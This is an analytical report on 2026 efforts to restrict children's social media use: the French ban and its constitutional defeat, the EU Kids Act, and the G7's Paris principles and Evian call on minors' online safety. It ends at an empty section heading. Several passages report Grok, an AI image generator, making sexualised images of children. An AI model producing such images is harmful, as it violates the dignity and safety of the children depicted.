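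The ban was too broad because it applied regardless of a service's features, content, dangers or existing protections, with only narrow exceptions. The Council pointed out that the exceptions did not cover communication apps, online games with strong social features, services where people share leisure interests or help each other, or networks linked to school activities. Parliament had not established that all of these services endangered children.

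The law also did not let parents lift the ban, narrow it or authorise a particular service after learning about the risks. The same rule applied to a 14-year-old and a 7-year-old, whatever their maturity or family situation.

The last reason concerned privacy. To keep out children under 15, platforms would have had to make every user prove their age, including adults. The law set no conditions or limits for that proof, and the Council held that the law therefore lacked the guarantees that the right to privacy requires.

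This put the French government in a difficult position. The Commission had told France not to impose its own age-verification duties on platforms, but the Constitutional Council then faulted the law for not specifying how age verification would work. The Council also found that the law lacked a role for parents. The Senate's version had included one, but the Commission had objected to national duties on that as well. France might satisfy both the Commission and the Council by writing privacy limits into its law without ordering platforms to carry out checks, but the difference between the two is small.

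The rest of the law survived and appeared in the official gazette on 25 August (Lausson, 2026, *« Une école sans téléphone »*). It extends the existing ban on mobile phones in primary and middle schools to upper secondary schools, with exceptions that each school sets in its own rules. Schools must also teach pupils, staff and parents about the addictive nature of social networks. These measures concern the school day and do not regulate the platforms.

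### The second attempt

Macron responded by asking his government for a "legally strong" new text that Parliament could adopt by spring 2027, while former prime minister Gabriel Attal called for a referendum, according to Telecompaper's *French court blocks social media ban for under-15s*. Macron also wrote to von der Leyen on 29 August, asking for EU legislation to "harmonise a ban on access to social media platforms" for under-15s, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *Macron urges EU ban on social media for under 15s*.

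The Next Web's *Macron asks Brussels for an under-15s social media ban* objects that the letter does not explain how a European ban would solve the problem of age verification. That criticism is fair, but an EU law could both order large platforms to check ages and set the privacy rules for those checks, which France cannot do alone. The law would still have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so a different court would face the same questions about expression, privacy and proportionality.

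The new French draft is much closer to the Council's reasoning. It would let children aged 13 to 15 use social media with their parents' permission, according to Euractiv's *La France opte pour des restrictions moins strictes sur les réseaux sociaux*. It also focuses on about ten harmful or addictive features, including autoplay, night-time notifications and contact with strangers' accounts, according to *法国就15岁以下未成年人社媒禁令向欧盟提交新版法案*, from the Chinese business site 钛媒体, which cites state television. The draft would no longer ban teenagers whose parents agree, although headlines such as Euronews' *France submits new proposal to ban social media for under-15s* (2026) still called it a ban.

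| French text | Rule for children under 15 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly, 26 January | General ban | The Senate rewrote it |
| Senate, 30 March | Ban on listed networks; parental permission for the rest | The Commission objected |
| Compromise, 21 July | General ban with narrow exceptions | The Constitutional Council struck it down |
| Government draft, 14 September | Restrictions tied to harmful features; parental permission from 13 | Not adopted by early December |

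Three days after France notified this draft, the Commission presented its EU Kids Act. According to Boero (2026), in *L'UE veut interdire les réseaux sociaux aux mineurs*, the regulation would keep under-13s off social networks across the Union, control access up to 15 and require new protections for minors. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the proposal before it can become law.

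The EU proposal could still delay national laws immediately. Austria wanted to ban social media for under-14s, and the Commission asked it to wait at least a year while the EU adopted common rules. Loupia (2026) reports in *Réseaux sociaux interdits aux mineurs* that this freeze applies to all competing national drafts and that France is not guaranteed an exception. EU notification rules allow a twelve-month wait when the Commission has already proposed legislation on the same subject. Counted from 14 September, that wait would prevent France from adopting its draft until September 2027, after Macron's spring target and four months after his term ends.

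Support in Paris has also weakened. The government was trying to relaunch the ban in early December, but the Senate's European affairs committee adopted a draft resolution favouring "graduated" EU rules that make platforms responsible for the design of their services. According to Bador-Fritche's *Protection des mineurs en ligne* (2026), one of the resolution's two sponsors was Morin-Desailly, who had co-written the July compromise. In November, Euronews' *Réseaux sociaux* (2026) described the rest of Europe as hesitating between shutting young people out and building its own platforms.

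### How strong is the case for a ban?

Macron's basic argument is that children should have the same protection online as offline. In its notice to Brussels, France argues that social networks should not admit children who are too young for them, just as shops may not sell tobacco or alcohol to minors. It justifies the choice of 15 by noting that French children can consent to the use of their personal data at that age and start upper secondary school at about the same time. In July Macron also made his case on public health grounds in an article written with Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization.

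The comparison with tobacco is flawed because cigarettes harm everyone who smokes them and offer children no benefit, whereas social networks also give them conversations, news and help with homework. For this reason, the Constitutional Council treated access as a freedom that Parliament had to justify restricting. The comparison works better for particular features, since a 12-year-old loses little if a video app stops sending notifications at midnight.

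Nearly two thirds of respondents in an EU survey wanted EU rules restricting children's access to social media by age, according to the European Commission's *Europeans concerned about child safety online as new report publishes recommendations* (2026). Their main worries were cyberbullying and harassment (71%) and grooming and sexual exploitation (70%). The survey doesn't show whether an age limit would reduce either danger.

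Research on whether social media harms teenagers is less conclusive than the political debate suggests. In one of the best-known studies, from 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States. They found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Such data also cannot show whether screen use makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers spend more time on screens.

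Supporters of a ban reasonably reply that an average across all teenagers can hide serious harm to a minority, and that a measure of all digital technology is weak evidence about the effects of a particular feed or a stranger's messages. Governments also often act on risks to children before the science is settled. But if certain features harm some children, that is a reason to target those features, which favors the September draft over the July law.

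Evasion is another problem. After the Assembly's vote in January, some French teenagers acknowledged the risks of overuse, while others laughed off the ban and promised to get round it, according to an AFP report in Energy Daily (2026). They could lie about their age, borrow an adult's account or use software that makes them appear to be in another country. Olivia Brown of the consumer group Euroconsumers told Euronews (2026) that "banning social media doesn't make the internet safer" and only moves the problem elsewhere. A ban that some children evade may still help. Many children join a network mainly because their friends are on it, so if most of a class stays off, the others have less reason to join.

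Australia's law, the first large test of such a ban, has applied since 10 December 2025. It requires platforms such as TikTok, Snapchat and Facebook to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. Companies risk fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, and parents cannot waive the limit. The French text of July also set a strict age limit, but it did not include the duty on companies or the fines.

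In January 2026 Australia's regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, announced that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts they had identified as belonging to under-16s. This shows that a law with penalties can make platforms act quickly and on a large scale. But the companies supplied the figure, and it is the number of accounts, not children. One child may have had several accounts, some of them unused, and a child who lost one could have opened another with a false date of birth.

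The number of accounts closed in Australia is some evidence of enforcement but almost none of benefits, because it has no comparison group and does not measure sleep, bullying or mental health. To find out whether the law made children better off, researchers would need to follow the same children before and after it began, ask what they used, and compare them with similar children in a country without such a law.

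The privacy objection is partly technical. If platforms check identity documents themselves, they collect sensitive data on both adults and children, and a leak could expose who uses which service. A better system has a separate organisation check the user's age and send the platform only a yes or a no. Fegert and Melchior recommend privacy-preserving checks like this, and age assurance also appears in the G7's texts. Such systems reduce the privacy risk considerably but do not remove it, since someone still has to verify the user's age. Adults without suitable documents may also lose access.

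A ban could also cut off children who find support online that they lack at home or at school, for instance because of an illness, a disability or their sexuality. The new French draft's remedy is parental permission, which helps many families but does least for teenagers whose parents don't support them. An exception for support services would help more, and the Constitutional Council's complaint about services where people help each other lends some support to that idea.

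On the political right, members of Spain's Vox party and some Italian lawmakers consider such bans excessive state intervention and prefer education and parental control. The German youth council, Bundesjugendring, opposes bans for a different reason. In *Recommendations from the European “Special Panel on Child Safety Online”*, it asks the EU to regulate platforms effectively and enforce existing rules instead of excluding young people. Brown likewise calls blanket bans a political shortcut that lets platforms avoid responsibility. An age limit can be combined with better design, as in the panel's report, but a government that has announced a ban may feel less pressure to do the slower work on design, which would also protect 15- to 17-year-olds.

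### What a ban would do about AI-made sexual images

A social media ban would only slightly reduce the harm that caused the outcry in January. An effective age limit might have kept some younger teenagers, and their photographs, off X. It would also have spared some children from seeing such images of themselves or their classmates.

The ban would not stop anyone from making the images. A parent, a sports club or an older friend can post a photograph of a 12-year-old who has never had an account. The person who alters it may be an adult or a 16-year-old classmate, and the ban would not affect either of them. The July text would probably not have covered Grok's own app and website either, because it applied to services that connect users with each other, which a stand-alone chatbot does not do.

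The age limit also leaves out many victims, because it covers only half of the age range in UNICEF's survey of deepfake abuse. A 16-year-old girl could keep her account, and her photographs would be as exposed as before. The French bill contained no rules for companies that build image generators or people who misuse them.

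## What did the G7 digital ministers agree in Paris in May?

On 29 May 2026, the G7's digital ministers adopted seven common principles on the online safety of minors, meaning anyone under 18. The ministers want effective age checks, protective default settings and feeds that are not designed to hold children's attention for as long as possible. They also want governments and companies to prevent child sexual abuse material, including material made with AI. The principles are not binding, and the ministers set no minimum age, deadline or penalty. They also did not assign any organisation to check whether the principles are carried out.

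### The meeting and the declaration

France chaired the meeting at its economy ministry in Paris. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, led the digital track with Roland Lescure, the economy and finance minister. The ministry's list of participants included Liz Kendall for Britain, Karsten Wildberger for Germany, Evan Solomon for Canada, Henna Virkkunen for the European Commission and Kratsios for the United States. The five invited countries had breakfast with the ministers and a half-hour session in the late afternoon. The organisers scheduled that session for after the ministers were due to adopt the declaration, so the guests could comment on the text but no longer change it.

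Officials had negotiated since February and held their last round of talks on 26 and 27 May. e-Enfance, a French association that supports young victims of online abuse, took part in parallel discussions for several months and attended a meeting that Le Hénanff organised on 28 May. UNICEF gave ministers evidence on online harms and ways to reduce them.

The main text, the G7's *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), covers secure AI, smaller businesses' use of AI, the digital sector's use of energy and other resources, and the protection of minors. According to news reports, it has four annexes, one for each theme. In *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), however, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications attached only two documents to the declaration: the Common Principles and a paper on what "open" AI means.

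Ministers backed these supporting papers to different degrees. They "support" the Common Principles but only "note" France's efforts to compile an overview of good practice on energy and resources. In diplomatic language, governments that "note" a document have seen it without endorsing it. On minors, France got every member to agree.

### The seven principles

The G7's *Common Set of Principles defining a safer and more secure digital space for minors* (2026) is three pages long. The ministers often don't say who should act, and they attach conditions to most of their requests.

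| Principle | What ministers want | Who should act | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Age assurance | Effective checks that keep minors from pornography and other products illegal for them, and reduce their exposure to risky services | Not stated | Existing laws; the least invasive means; technical feasibility |
| 2. Safety by design | Protective default settings; limits on location tracking, unwanted contact and habit-forming functions | Mainly service providers, by implication | Governments and others are still to discuss the settings |
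| 3. CSAM and NCII | Prevention of abuse material and of crimes involving intimate images; help for victims; well-equipped investigators | Mostly not stated | Members' current legal obligations |
| 4. Parental controls | Easy tools for managing privacy, screen time, content and accounts; awareness campaigns | Providers and governments for the campaigns; not stated for the tools | Privacy; tools work together only "when technically feasible" |
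| 5. Education | Digital and AI literacy; ways to recognise synthetic content; clear terms and reporting channels | Providers for the tools; not stated for the teaching | Providers need only "promote" many of the tools |
| 6. Risk assessment | Regular work to find and reduce risks; alert systems; reporting that children can use | Digital services | Current legal obligations; room for innovation |
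| 7. Cooperation | Consultation, impartial evaluation and data sharing | Providers, governments and researchers | No duty to share any particular data |

France got less than it wanted on age checks. Its press kit for the meeting says the principles were intended to include age controls that exclude self-declaration, where users just enter a date of birth. The press kit also contains good evidence that self-declaration fails: 67% of French children aged 8 to 10 say they have a social media account, although the networks generally admit only those over 13.

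The adopted text does not rule out self-declaration. Asking users for their date of birth is hardly "robust" or "reliable", as Principle 1 requires, but a company could defend it by noting that checks must also be risk-based, fair and minimally invasive. The published documents do not show who resisted the stricter wording.

Some of the conditions in Principle 1 protect both children and adults. Ministers wanted age checks to preserve privacy and to allow for parental consent "when needed". The French ban that the Constitutional Council struck down in August lacked both safeguards. Parliament had no duty to follow the G7 text, but these conditions foreshadowed the ban's legal problems.

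The document's boldest statement, in Principle 2, is that recommendation systems "should not maximize minors' attention and engagement online". These systems choose which posts or videos a user sees next, typically by predicting what the user will watch, like or reply to and ranking the material accordingly. Under the principle, they should instead favour age-appropriate content, reduce exposure to risks and give parents and minors more control.

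This affects revenue for ad-funded platforms, because users who stay longer see more ads. A company that followed the sentence would have to rank content for minors by some other goal. It would also have to know which users are minors, so this part of Principle 2 depends on the age checks in Principle 1.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had complied. Ranking systems combine many signals, and a company can plausibly deny that it "maximises" any one of them. Ministers proposed no measure, such as the time teenagers spend on a feed before and after a change, and did not ask companies to disclose their ranking goals. Because the text mentions user settings, a platform could also claim to comply by adding a switch that few children use. The request for protective defaults elsewhere in Principle 2 suggests that such a switch would not be enough, but no one has the authority to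 settle the question.

Ministers were also careful about the evidence on whether engagement-driven features harm children. They wrote that "concerns have been raised", including by scientists, and that such features "can lead to" compulsive use, but they did not state the harm as fact. That caution seems justified given how mixed the research is.

Principle 7 is weak on data access, where outside researchers most need help. Ministers say that data sharing "can improve understanding of the relevant risks", but they ask nothing of any company. The UK government's announcement, *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*, describes a stronger agreement, that data sharing between platforms, parents and researchers "should be improved". A duty to give researchers access to data would have made the January estimates of Grok's sexualised images much more certain.

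### AI-made abuse images and chatbots

Principle 3 contains the document's only "must". The creation and distribution of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and criminal activity related to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), "must be prevented", and ministers specify that this includes responding to AI-generated material. The mention of AI was worth including after the Grok scandal because it rules out the argument that a synthetic picture of a child falls outside the commitment. Ministers also call for urgent action against the continued circulation of CSAM.

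The sentence does not specify who must prevent it, which could be the police, the social network that hosts an image or the company whose software made it. It applies only in line with members' "current applicable legal obligations", so no government has to pass a new law. For intimate images, ministers covered only "criminal activity", and what counts as a crime varies by country. It is unclear whether Principle 3 covers Grok's pictures of girls in bikinis.

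Most of the practical steps in Principle 3 come after someone has made an image: stopping its circulation, helping the victim and equipping investigators. Ministers did not mention nudification tools, ask AI companies to refuse requests to undress people, or ask them to test image generators for this kind of misuse before release. The general provisions on safety by design and risk assessment might apply to an image generator if it counts as a "digital service", which ministers did not define. But ministers wrote those provisions mainly to protect young users, and the examples they gave are accounts, screen time and parental settings, which do not help a child who has never used the tool.

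The main declaration adds little about sexual images. Its section on secure AI lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological capabilities as examples of misuse, but not sexual images. The French ministry's press kit had called it essential for members to recognise that people can use AI-made content to violate others' dignity, but the adopted passage on AI-generated content refers to deception and fraud instead. Ministers acknowledge only in the section on minors that intimate images and sexualised content "may disproportionately affect girls and young women".

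Ministers agreed to continue expert discussions on detecting synthetic content. The discussions may help improve a French "meta-detector", an open-source tool that runs several detection programs on the same content and compares their results. Detection can help the police tell whether an image shows a real child in danger, but it does little to help the victim of a fake.

In the introduction to the principles, ministers warn that chatbots can worsen existing risks and create new ones. Their concerns include "manipulative simulated interactions", such as a companion chatbot pressuring a lonely teenager to keep talking. None of the seven principles mentions chatbots, so the British announcement overstates the result by listing the risks of AI chatbots among the things on which the principles are "centred".

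Principle 2 covers "interactions and features that are not age appropriate", which a regulator could reasonably apply to a chatbot. But a company would find no guidance on whether its chatbot may engage in romantic role-play with a 14-year-old, or how it should respond to a child who mentions suicide.

### Would platforms have "no choice but to change"?

Le Hénanff was far more optimistic at the press conference after the meeting. She said the declaration would make it possible "to be far more demanding" towards platforms and "leave them no choice but to change their way of working", according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact*, an AFP report.

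The wording does not support the second half of her claim. In the closing paragraph, ministers "call on" companies to put the principles into action and to work with others to find "practical ways" of doing so. The call is not binding and sets no deadline or fines, and no G7 body will publish a report on companies' performance. The members promised to cooperate more closely and to define common research priorities, but did not commit to any particular law or budget.

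Governments also have a lot of freedom in implementing the principles, as ministers noted that "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches". The members' laws differ so much that they probably would not have agreed without this clause. But it makes almost any national policy compatible with the text. One country could ban social media for under-15s, another could require strict age checks only for pornography, and a third could rely on parental controls, and all three could say they were following the Common Principles. The text also sets no minimum age, which has the same effect. France was then trying to pass its own age limit, and the G7 text neither helped nor hindered that effort.

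A weaker version of Le Hénanff's claim is defensible. All seven G7 governments have endorsed the demands on default settings and recommendation systems, so companies can no longer tell any one of them that its demands are eccentric. A regulator with legal powers can also cite the text when it explains what it expects. Governments can be "more demanding" in that sense, but the pressure would come from national or EU law.

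Child-protection organisations welcomed the agreement but asked for it to go further. e-Enfance said it would work to have the principles turned into "effective obligations". In UNICEF's *First-ever G7 principles to protect children online* (2026), Kitty van der Heijden, the agency's deputy executive director, called the agreement "a pivotal moment for children" but said the priority now was quickly "turning these ambitious principles into concrete obligations". Both statements imply that the principles did not yet impose such obligations.

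UNICEF also urged the G7 to publish and deliver "the agreed implementation plan with clear timelines and accountability". Neither the declaration nor the Common Principles contains such a plan. France had wanted a plan, and perhaps also a scientific platform on risks to minors. Ministers said of the platform only that the French presidency "will initiate discussions on building a scientific initiative". The leaders later welcomed the principles in the G7 (2026) call issued at Evian.

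### What did the United States resist?

AFP reported a "limited deal", with progress on protecting children but only a passing reference to the energy used by AI, the main point of dispute with the United States. Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* also distinguishes between the two subjects, reporting that American reservations made the declaration less ambitious on the sustainability of data centres.

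The American objections on energy are well documented, though mostly by the French side. AFP's *Digital G7 discusses online child protection* (2026) reports that, according to the finance ministry, even the title "environmental impact of digital technology" was a "red line" for the US delegation. The negotiators renamed the topic "supporting the resilience and performance of the digital sector". In the final declaration, ministers accept that AI will put growing pressure on electricity grids and consume more natural resources, but do not mention climate or emissions. Le Hénanff acknowledged that France had wanted more, but called it "a huge step" that the Americans had agreed that the subject was worth discussing.

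Before the meeting, the French hosts expected common ground on child protection, and afterwards they reported finding it. None of these accounts describes an American objection to the principles on minors. The US signature mattered in itself because France had failed to get the United States to join the declaration at the AI summit it hosted in Paris in February 2025.

American reluctance may still have influenced the text on minors indirectly. Two days before the ministers met, French officials told reporters that the United States was unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players", according to E&E News' *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech, regulating Big Tech*. A government with that position would be unlikely to accept penalties for platforms or an international monitoring body. But France's February programme had not proposed penalties either, so it would be wrong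 to assume that the United States removed them. Other members also had reasons to avoid new international duties. The EU, for example, already has its own rules for platforms.

Editing errors in the published texts suggest late changes to the wording on energy and on minors' safety, but they do not show who asked for them. The energy section of the declaration has two stray closing brackets next to words about resilience and affordability. Negotiators normally put brackets around wording they have not yet agreed. In the University of Toronto's online copy of the Common Principles (G7, 2026), minors' safety "is ensured safeguarded" by risk management, while the French government's copy has only "safeguarded". Someone apparently replaced "ensured", which promises a result, with the milder "safeguarded" and forgot to delete the original.

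### What was new?

The British government and UNICEF both presented the agreement as a first. It was the first G7 text from digital ministers devoted entirely to the safety of minors, but the group had made related commitments for years. In April 2021 the digital ministers adopted the G7 (2021) *Internet Safety Principles*, which included safety by design, media literacy and corporate transparency. One principle was that companies should prioritise protecting children on any service that children might use.

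Five months later the G7 agreed an action plan against child sexual abuse and published it in *Protecting against online exploitation, violence and abuse* (2021). The action plan is narrower than the Common Principles but more specific about what governments should do. Members promised to continue a G7 working group, develop a plan for dealing jointly with technology companies, and strengthen police cooperation through Interpol and Europol, including shared databases of abuse images. AI appears in the action plan only as a possible aid to police investigations.

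The G7 had already raised the problem of AI-made CSAM, which Principle 3 mentions, before 2026. In a 2023 appeal to technology companies, the G7 interior ministers warned that AI-generated abuse material could overburden the police and delay the identification of real victims.

The larger change was in the kinds of harm ministers addressed. The 2021 plan and the 2023 call deal with crimes against children. The Common Principles also cover the design of lawful online services, including feeds that encourage compulsive use, default privacy settings and notices that a child can understand. They also cover intimate images of people of any age, and their introduction mentions chatbots.

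Age checks also became much more prominent. The UK government's *Voluntary Principles to Counter Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse*, a 2020 list of 11 actions for companies, said that extra safety measures "may include considering whether users are children". In 2026 the G7 called effective age assurance "key" and put it first.

On abuse images, the Common Principles still rely on that voluntary list. Ministers refer to the 2021 action plan, under which industry is encouraged "at a minimum" to endorse the 2020 principles. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, not the G7, drafted those principles in consultation with the industry, according to the UK government's *Five Countries and tech firms agree groundbreaking principles to keep children safe*. Nearly every item begins "Companies seek to", which commits a company to an effort rather than a result.

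The record of this approach is discouraging. Two years after the launch, the Five Country Ministerial acknowledged in a statement that the volume and severity of abuse material online were "increasing rapidly year on year, despite current efforts". More children and more phones were online by then, and companies may have become better at finding the material, so the increase does not prove that the principles had no effect. But endorsing them clearly did not guarantee a safe service. Twitter was one of the first companies to endorse them, in March 2020, two years before Musk bought it and later renamed it X.

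## What did the leaders agree at Evian, and how does it compare with the pledge?

On 17 June 2026, the G7 leaders ended their summit at Evian with a call for "a safer digital space for minors". They said digital companies "must" detect and remove criminal sexual images, but used milder language for nearly everything else, including chatbots. Macron had kept his promise to make protecting children a G7 priority. However, the leaders did not ask the makers of image generators to test their products before release, although the Grok scandal had begun with an image generator.

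The leaders spent little of the summit on child protection. According to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026), they spent most of the three days on the war in Ukraine and a tentative deal to end the war with Iran. Officials therefore probably settled most of the wording beforehand, as they had in Paris.

### The five calls

The G7's *Leaders' Call on a Safer Digital Space for Minors* (2026) covers everyone under 18. The leaders make five calls, on age-appropriate services, chatbots, synthetic content, sexual abuse, and recruitment by extremists and criminals. They word some calls much more firmly than others.

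On online services in general, the leaders "call on" companies to give minors safe and age-appropriate experiences, using "effective and innovative" age assurance that preserves users' privacy. This request is subject to each country's laws and circumstances. The leaders themselves promise only to "work to ensure" such experiences "through all relevant tools". A government could cite that phrase to support either a social media ban or a campaign for parental controls.

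In a separate call on chatbots, the leaders recognise that conversational AI can undermine children's well-being and safety. They consider it "important" for companies to build in protective default settings, parental controls and age assurance "in a timely manner". Like the ministers, they give no guidance on romantic role-play or on children who mention suicide.

The wording is weakest on telling synthetic content from real. Companies can watermark AI-made pictures or attach a record of how the file was made, but this helps only if other companies' services can read the watermark or record. The leaders "support ongoing efforts by the industry" to make such methods more reliable and, "when feasible", compatible with each other. They also encourage governments and companies to keep talking.

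The leaders' firmest call is on sexual abuse. They say they "remain strongly committed" to prohibiting the generation, manipulation and distribution of child sexual abuse material, as well as criminal activity involving non-consensual intimate imagery, including deepfakes. To help prevent these crimes, companies "must implement effective detection and removal measures on their platforms", the only use of "must" in the text. US law has long required companies to report abuse material they find but not to search for it, so the United States made a real concession by agreeing to this sentence, even though the text is not binding.

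Removal was a problem in the Grok case, in which X left some of the sexualised images of children online for at least a week. Detection is harder, because platforms usually find abuse images by comparing the digital fingerprint of each upload with a database of images that investigators have already identified. A picture that a chatbot has just made is not in any database, so the platform needs software that estimates what the image shows and how old the person looks. That software can make the same mistakes about age as the people who counted Grok's images.

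Detection and removal also happen only after someone has made the image. The leaders come closest to addressing its creation when they call the prohibition "a non-negotiable principle in the development and deployment" of AI systems. A regulator could quote that to a company whose image generator undresses children. But the leaders don't specify how developers must follow the principle, such as by filtering requests or testing the product before release. They also attach the usual condition about national circumstances and legal frameworks. For intimate images of adults, they commit to prohibiting "criminal activity", which is already illegal.

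The last call concerns violent extremism, terrorism and organised crime, including gangs that recruit children for drug trafficking. The leaders agreed that companies "should" adopt safeguards and work with the police, which is firmer than the wording on chatbots but still a recommendation. Macron did not mention this subject in the passage on children in his Delhi speech.

Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea support the Call. According to its closing sentence, it reflects discussions between G7 members, who benefited from exchanges with these partners. India's support was a modest success for Macron, who had called on countries like India to back his measures, as Bloomberg reported in February. But the Call sets no age limit, so supporting it did not bring India into the "club" of countries planning bans that Macron had invited Modi to join.

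Japan's provisional translation, the G7's *青少年のためのより安全なデジタル空間に関する首脳による呼びかけ*, lists only Egypt, Kenya and South Korea as supporting partner countries. The English texts published by Canada and France list all five, including Brazil and India, in two places. The translators may have worked from a draft written before Brazil and India agreed, and the English list is more reliable.

### Which wording on chatbots is official?

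On the day of the summit, the Indian news agency ANI quoted the leaders' sentence on chatbots as "Providers need to develop and apply safety settings by default", in a report that NewKerala published as *G7 and Global Partners Launch Roadmap to Secure Digital Space for Minors* (2026). That wording is firmer than the text that the G7 issued through the Canadian prime minister's office, where the sentence begins "It is important for providers to develop and apply".

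The Élysée's web version of the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) confirms the Canadian wording, and the Japanese translation also uses the equivalent of "it is important". ANI may have received a late draft, or it may have edited the text itself, since its quotations also correct some of the official version's clumsy English. If the agency had a draft, someone softened the sentence shortly before publication, but the differences between the versions are too slight to prove this.

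The practical effect is small because neither wording binds companies, but officials negotiate such verbs carefully. "Need to" would have meant that companies' chatbots required these protections, whereas a company can agree that the protections are important and still delay them.

ANI described the Call as "demanding an immediate overhaul", which is stronger than either wording. The leaders set no date for companies and asked for action on chatbots "in a timely manner".

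### What changed between Paris and Evian

The leaders left out the boldest line in the G7 ministers' Common Principles from May, that recommendation systems "should not maximize minors' attention and engagement online". That line conflicts with the business model of ad-funded platforms. The leaders kept the sentence before it almost word for word, asking that these systems favour age-appropriate content and reduce exposure to risks. They also kept the request for tools that give parents and minors more control.

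The drafters of the Call probably left out the line about attention deliberately, since they worked closely from the ministers' text. In the English versions of the Call, minors' safety "is ensured safeguarded", an editing error that also appears in one online copy of the Common Principles. It is unclear whether a government objected to the line or an editor simply wanted a shorter text.

The leaders still mention features that maximise attention, but say only that they have "raised concerns". They welcome the Common Principles twice, so the ministers' line formally remains G7 policy. But a regulator who quotes it must now cite the ministers, and a platform can reply that the heads of government chose not to repeat it.

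The leaders also left out the ministers' calls for help for victims of intimate images and for default settings to protect minors from being located or contacted without consent. The ministers had promised to listen to minors when making policy, but the leaders' list of people to involve in research and the sharing of good practice includes researchers, schools and companies, but not children.

The Call is stronger than the Common Principles in some respects. The ministers wrote that abuse material "must be prevented" without saying by whom, whereas the leaders made companies responsible for detecting and removing it. The ministers mentioned chatbots in their introduction, but the leaders made a separate call about them. The leaders also added sexual extortion, which involves threatening to publish a victim's intimate images, and they want common standards for assessing how AI models affect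 minors' safety.

The leaders also asked the ministers to meet regularly and assess progress by the end of the year. They did not define progress or ask for a public report, but the request at least gave officials a reason to return to the subject while France still held the G7 presidency.

### The Call against the Delhi pledge

Macron's pledge was so loosely worded that almost any text on children would have fulfilled part of it. The table compares each part of what he said in Delhi with what the leaders agreed.

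| What Macron said in Delhi | What the leaders agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Child protection will be a G7 priority | A separate leaders' text on minors, with support from five partner countries | Met |
| Protection against AI abuse | A "must" on detecting and removing criminal sexual images; softer wording on chatbots; no request to test image generators | Met in part |
| Protection against other digital abuse | Calls on age-appropriate services, grooming, sexual extortion and criminal recruitment; nothing against maximising attention | Met in part |
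| No exposure online to what is "legally forbidden in the real world" | A prohibition of abuse material, but no general rule | Met in part |
| Platforms, governments and regulators working together | Encouragement of dialogue and cooperation with the police; no permanent body | Met in part |
| A ban on social networks for under-15s | Nothing on a minimum age | Absent, though Macron did not promise it for the G7 |

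On exposure to things forbidden to minors, the ministers came closer to Macron's principle than the leaders did. The ministers had asked for age checks to keep minors away from products illegal for them, such as pornography, alcohol and tobacco. The leaders asked for age checks without naming any of these products.

The leaders' joint text did not mention a minimum age, although four of the seven governments, including France, were planning or considering one at home. Britain announced its own ban for under-16s on the day the summit began, according to the University of Sheffield's *Can the G7 join together to protect young people online?*, and Canada was considering something similar. Germany had set up a committee to explore a ban for under-16s, according to *G7 France*, a publication prepared for the summit. Ursula von der Leyen also thanked Macron for putting the subject on the agenda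 when she arrived on 15 June, and said "the case for social media delays" was getting stronger (von der Leyen, 2026, *Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa*).

### Lunch with the AI companies

On the last day of the summit, the leaders had a working lunch with representatives of twelve technology companies. It lasted about 110 minutes, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026). Most companies sent their chief executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Meta sent Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. The other companies included the software company Salesforce and smaller AI developers such as Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada and Sakana AI of Japan. President Trump brought his secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce,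 according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

The Japanese list does not include SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, or TikTok and Snapchat, two of the networks on which children most often report sexual abuse. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, attended, but France had chosen most of the guests for their AI models. These guests suited the official theme better than they suited a discussion of online abuse.

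Another dispute overshadowed the meal. The previous week, the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had taken them offline to comply. Macron called it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of such models but criticised the response as "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report, Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). The other governments urgently wanted access to American AI, which only Trump could grant.

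The company heads mainly made proposals about advanced AI in general. Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Altman wanted an international forum to set standards for testing AI and provide impartial analysis of its risks. He urged democratic governments not to leave AI governance to private laboratories (ICTjournal, 2026, *Des garde-fous pour les mineurs, un cap pour l'IA*, citing Reuters).

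Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the group had discussed children's safety online. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, ended her remarks by stressing that AI developers should take account of risks in order to protect children. Leroux, Williams and End (2026) reported for AFP that some European members pushed for more protection of minors, and that such moves had irritated the United States.

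It is less certain what the leaders asked of the companies. According to La Nación's *El G7 llamó a los líderes de empresas de IA* (2026), they asked the executives at the meeting to guarantee safe, protected and age-appropriate experiences. That wording closely matches the Call, so the newspaper may have been describing the published text rather than a request made over lunch. Either way, the executives heard about the demand on the day the leaders published it.

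The companies made no binding promises, as Constantin reports. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told the Associated Press after the discussion of AI governance, "I think the consensus was we need something". Macron said at his closing press conference that regulation had become "imperative", but the executives accepted no specific duty towards children.

### A company that asked for more than the leaders did

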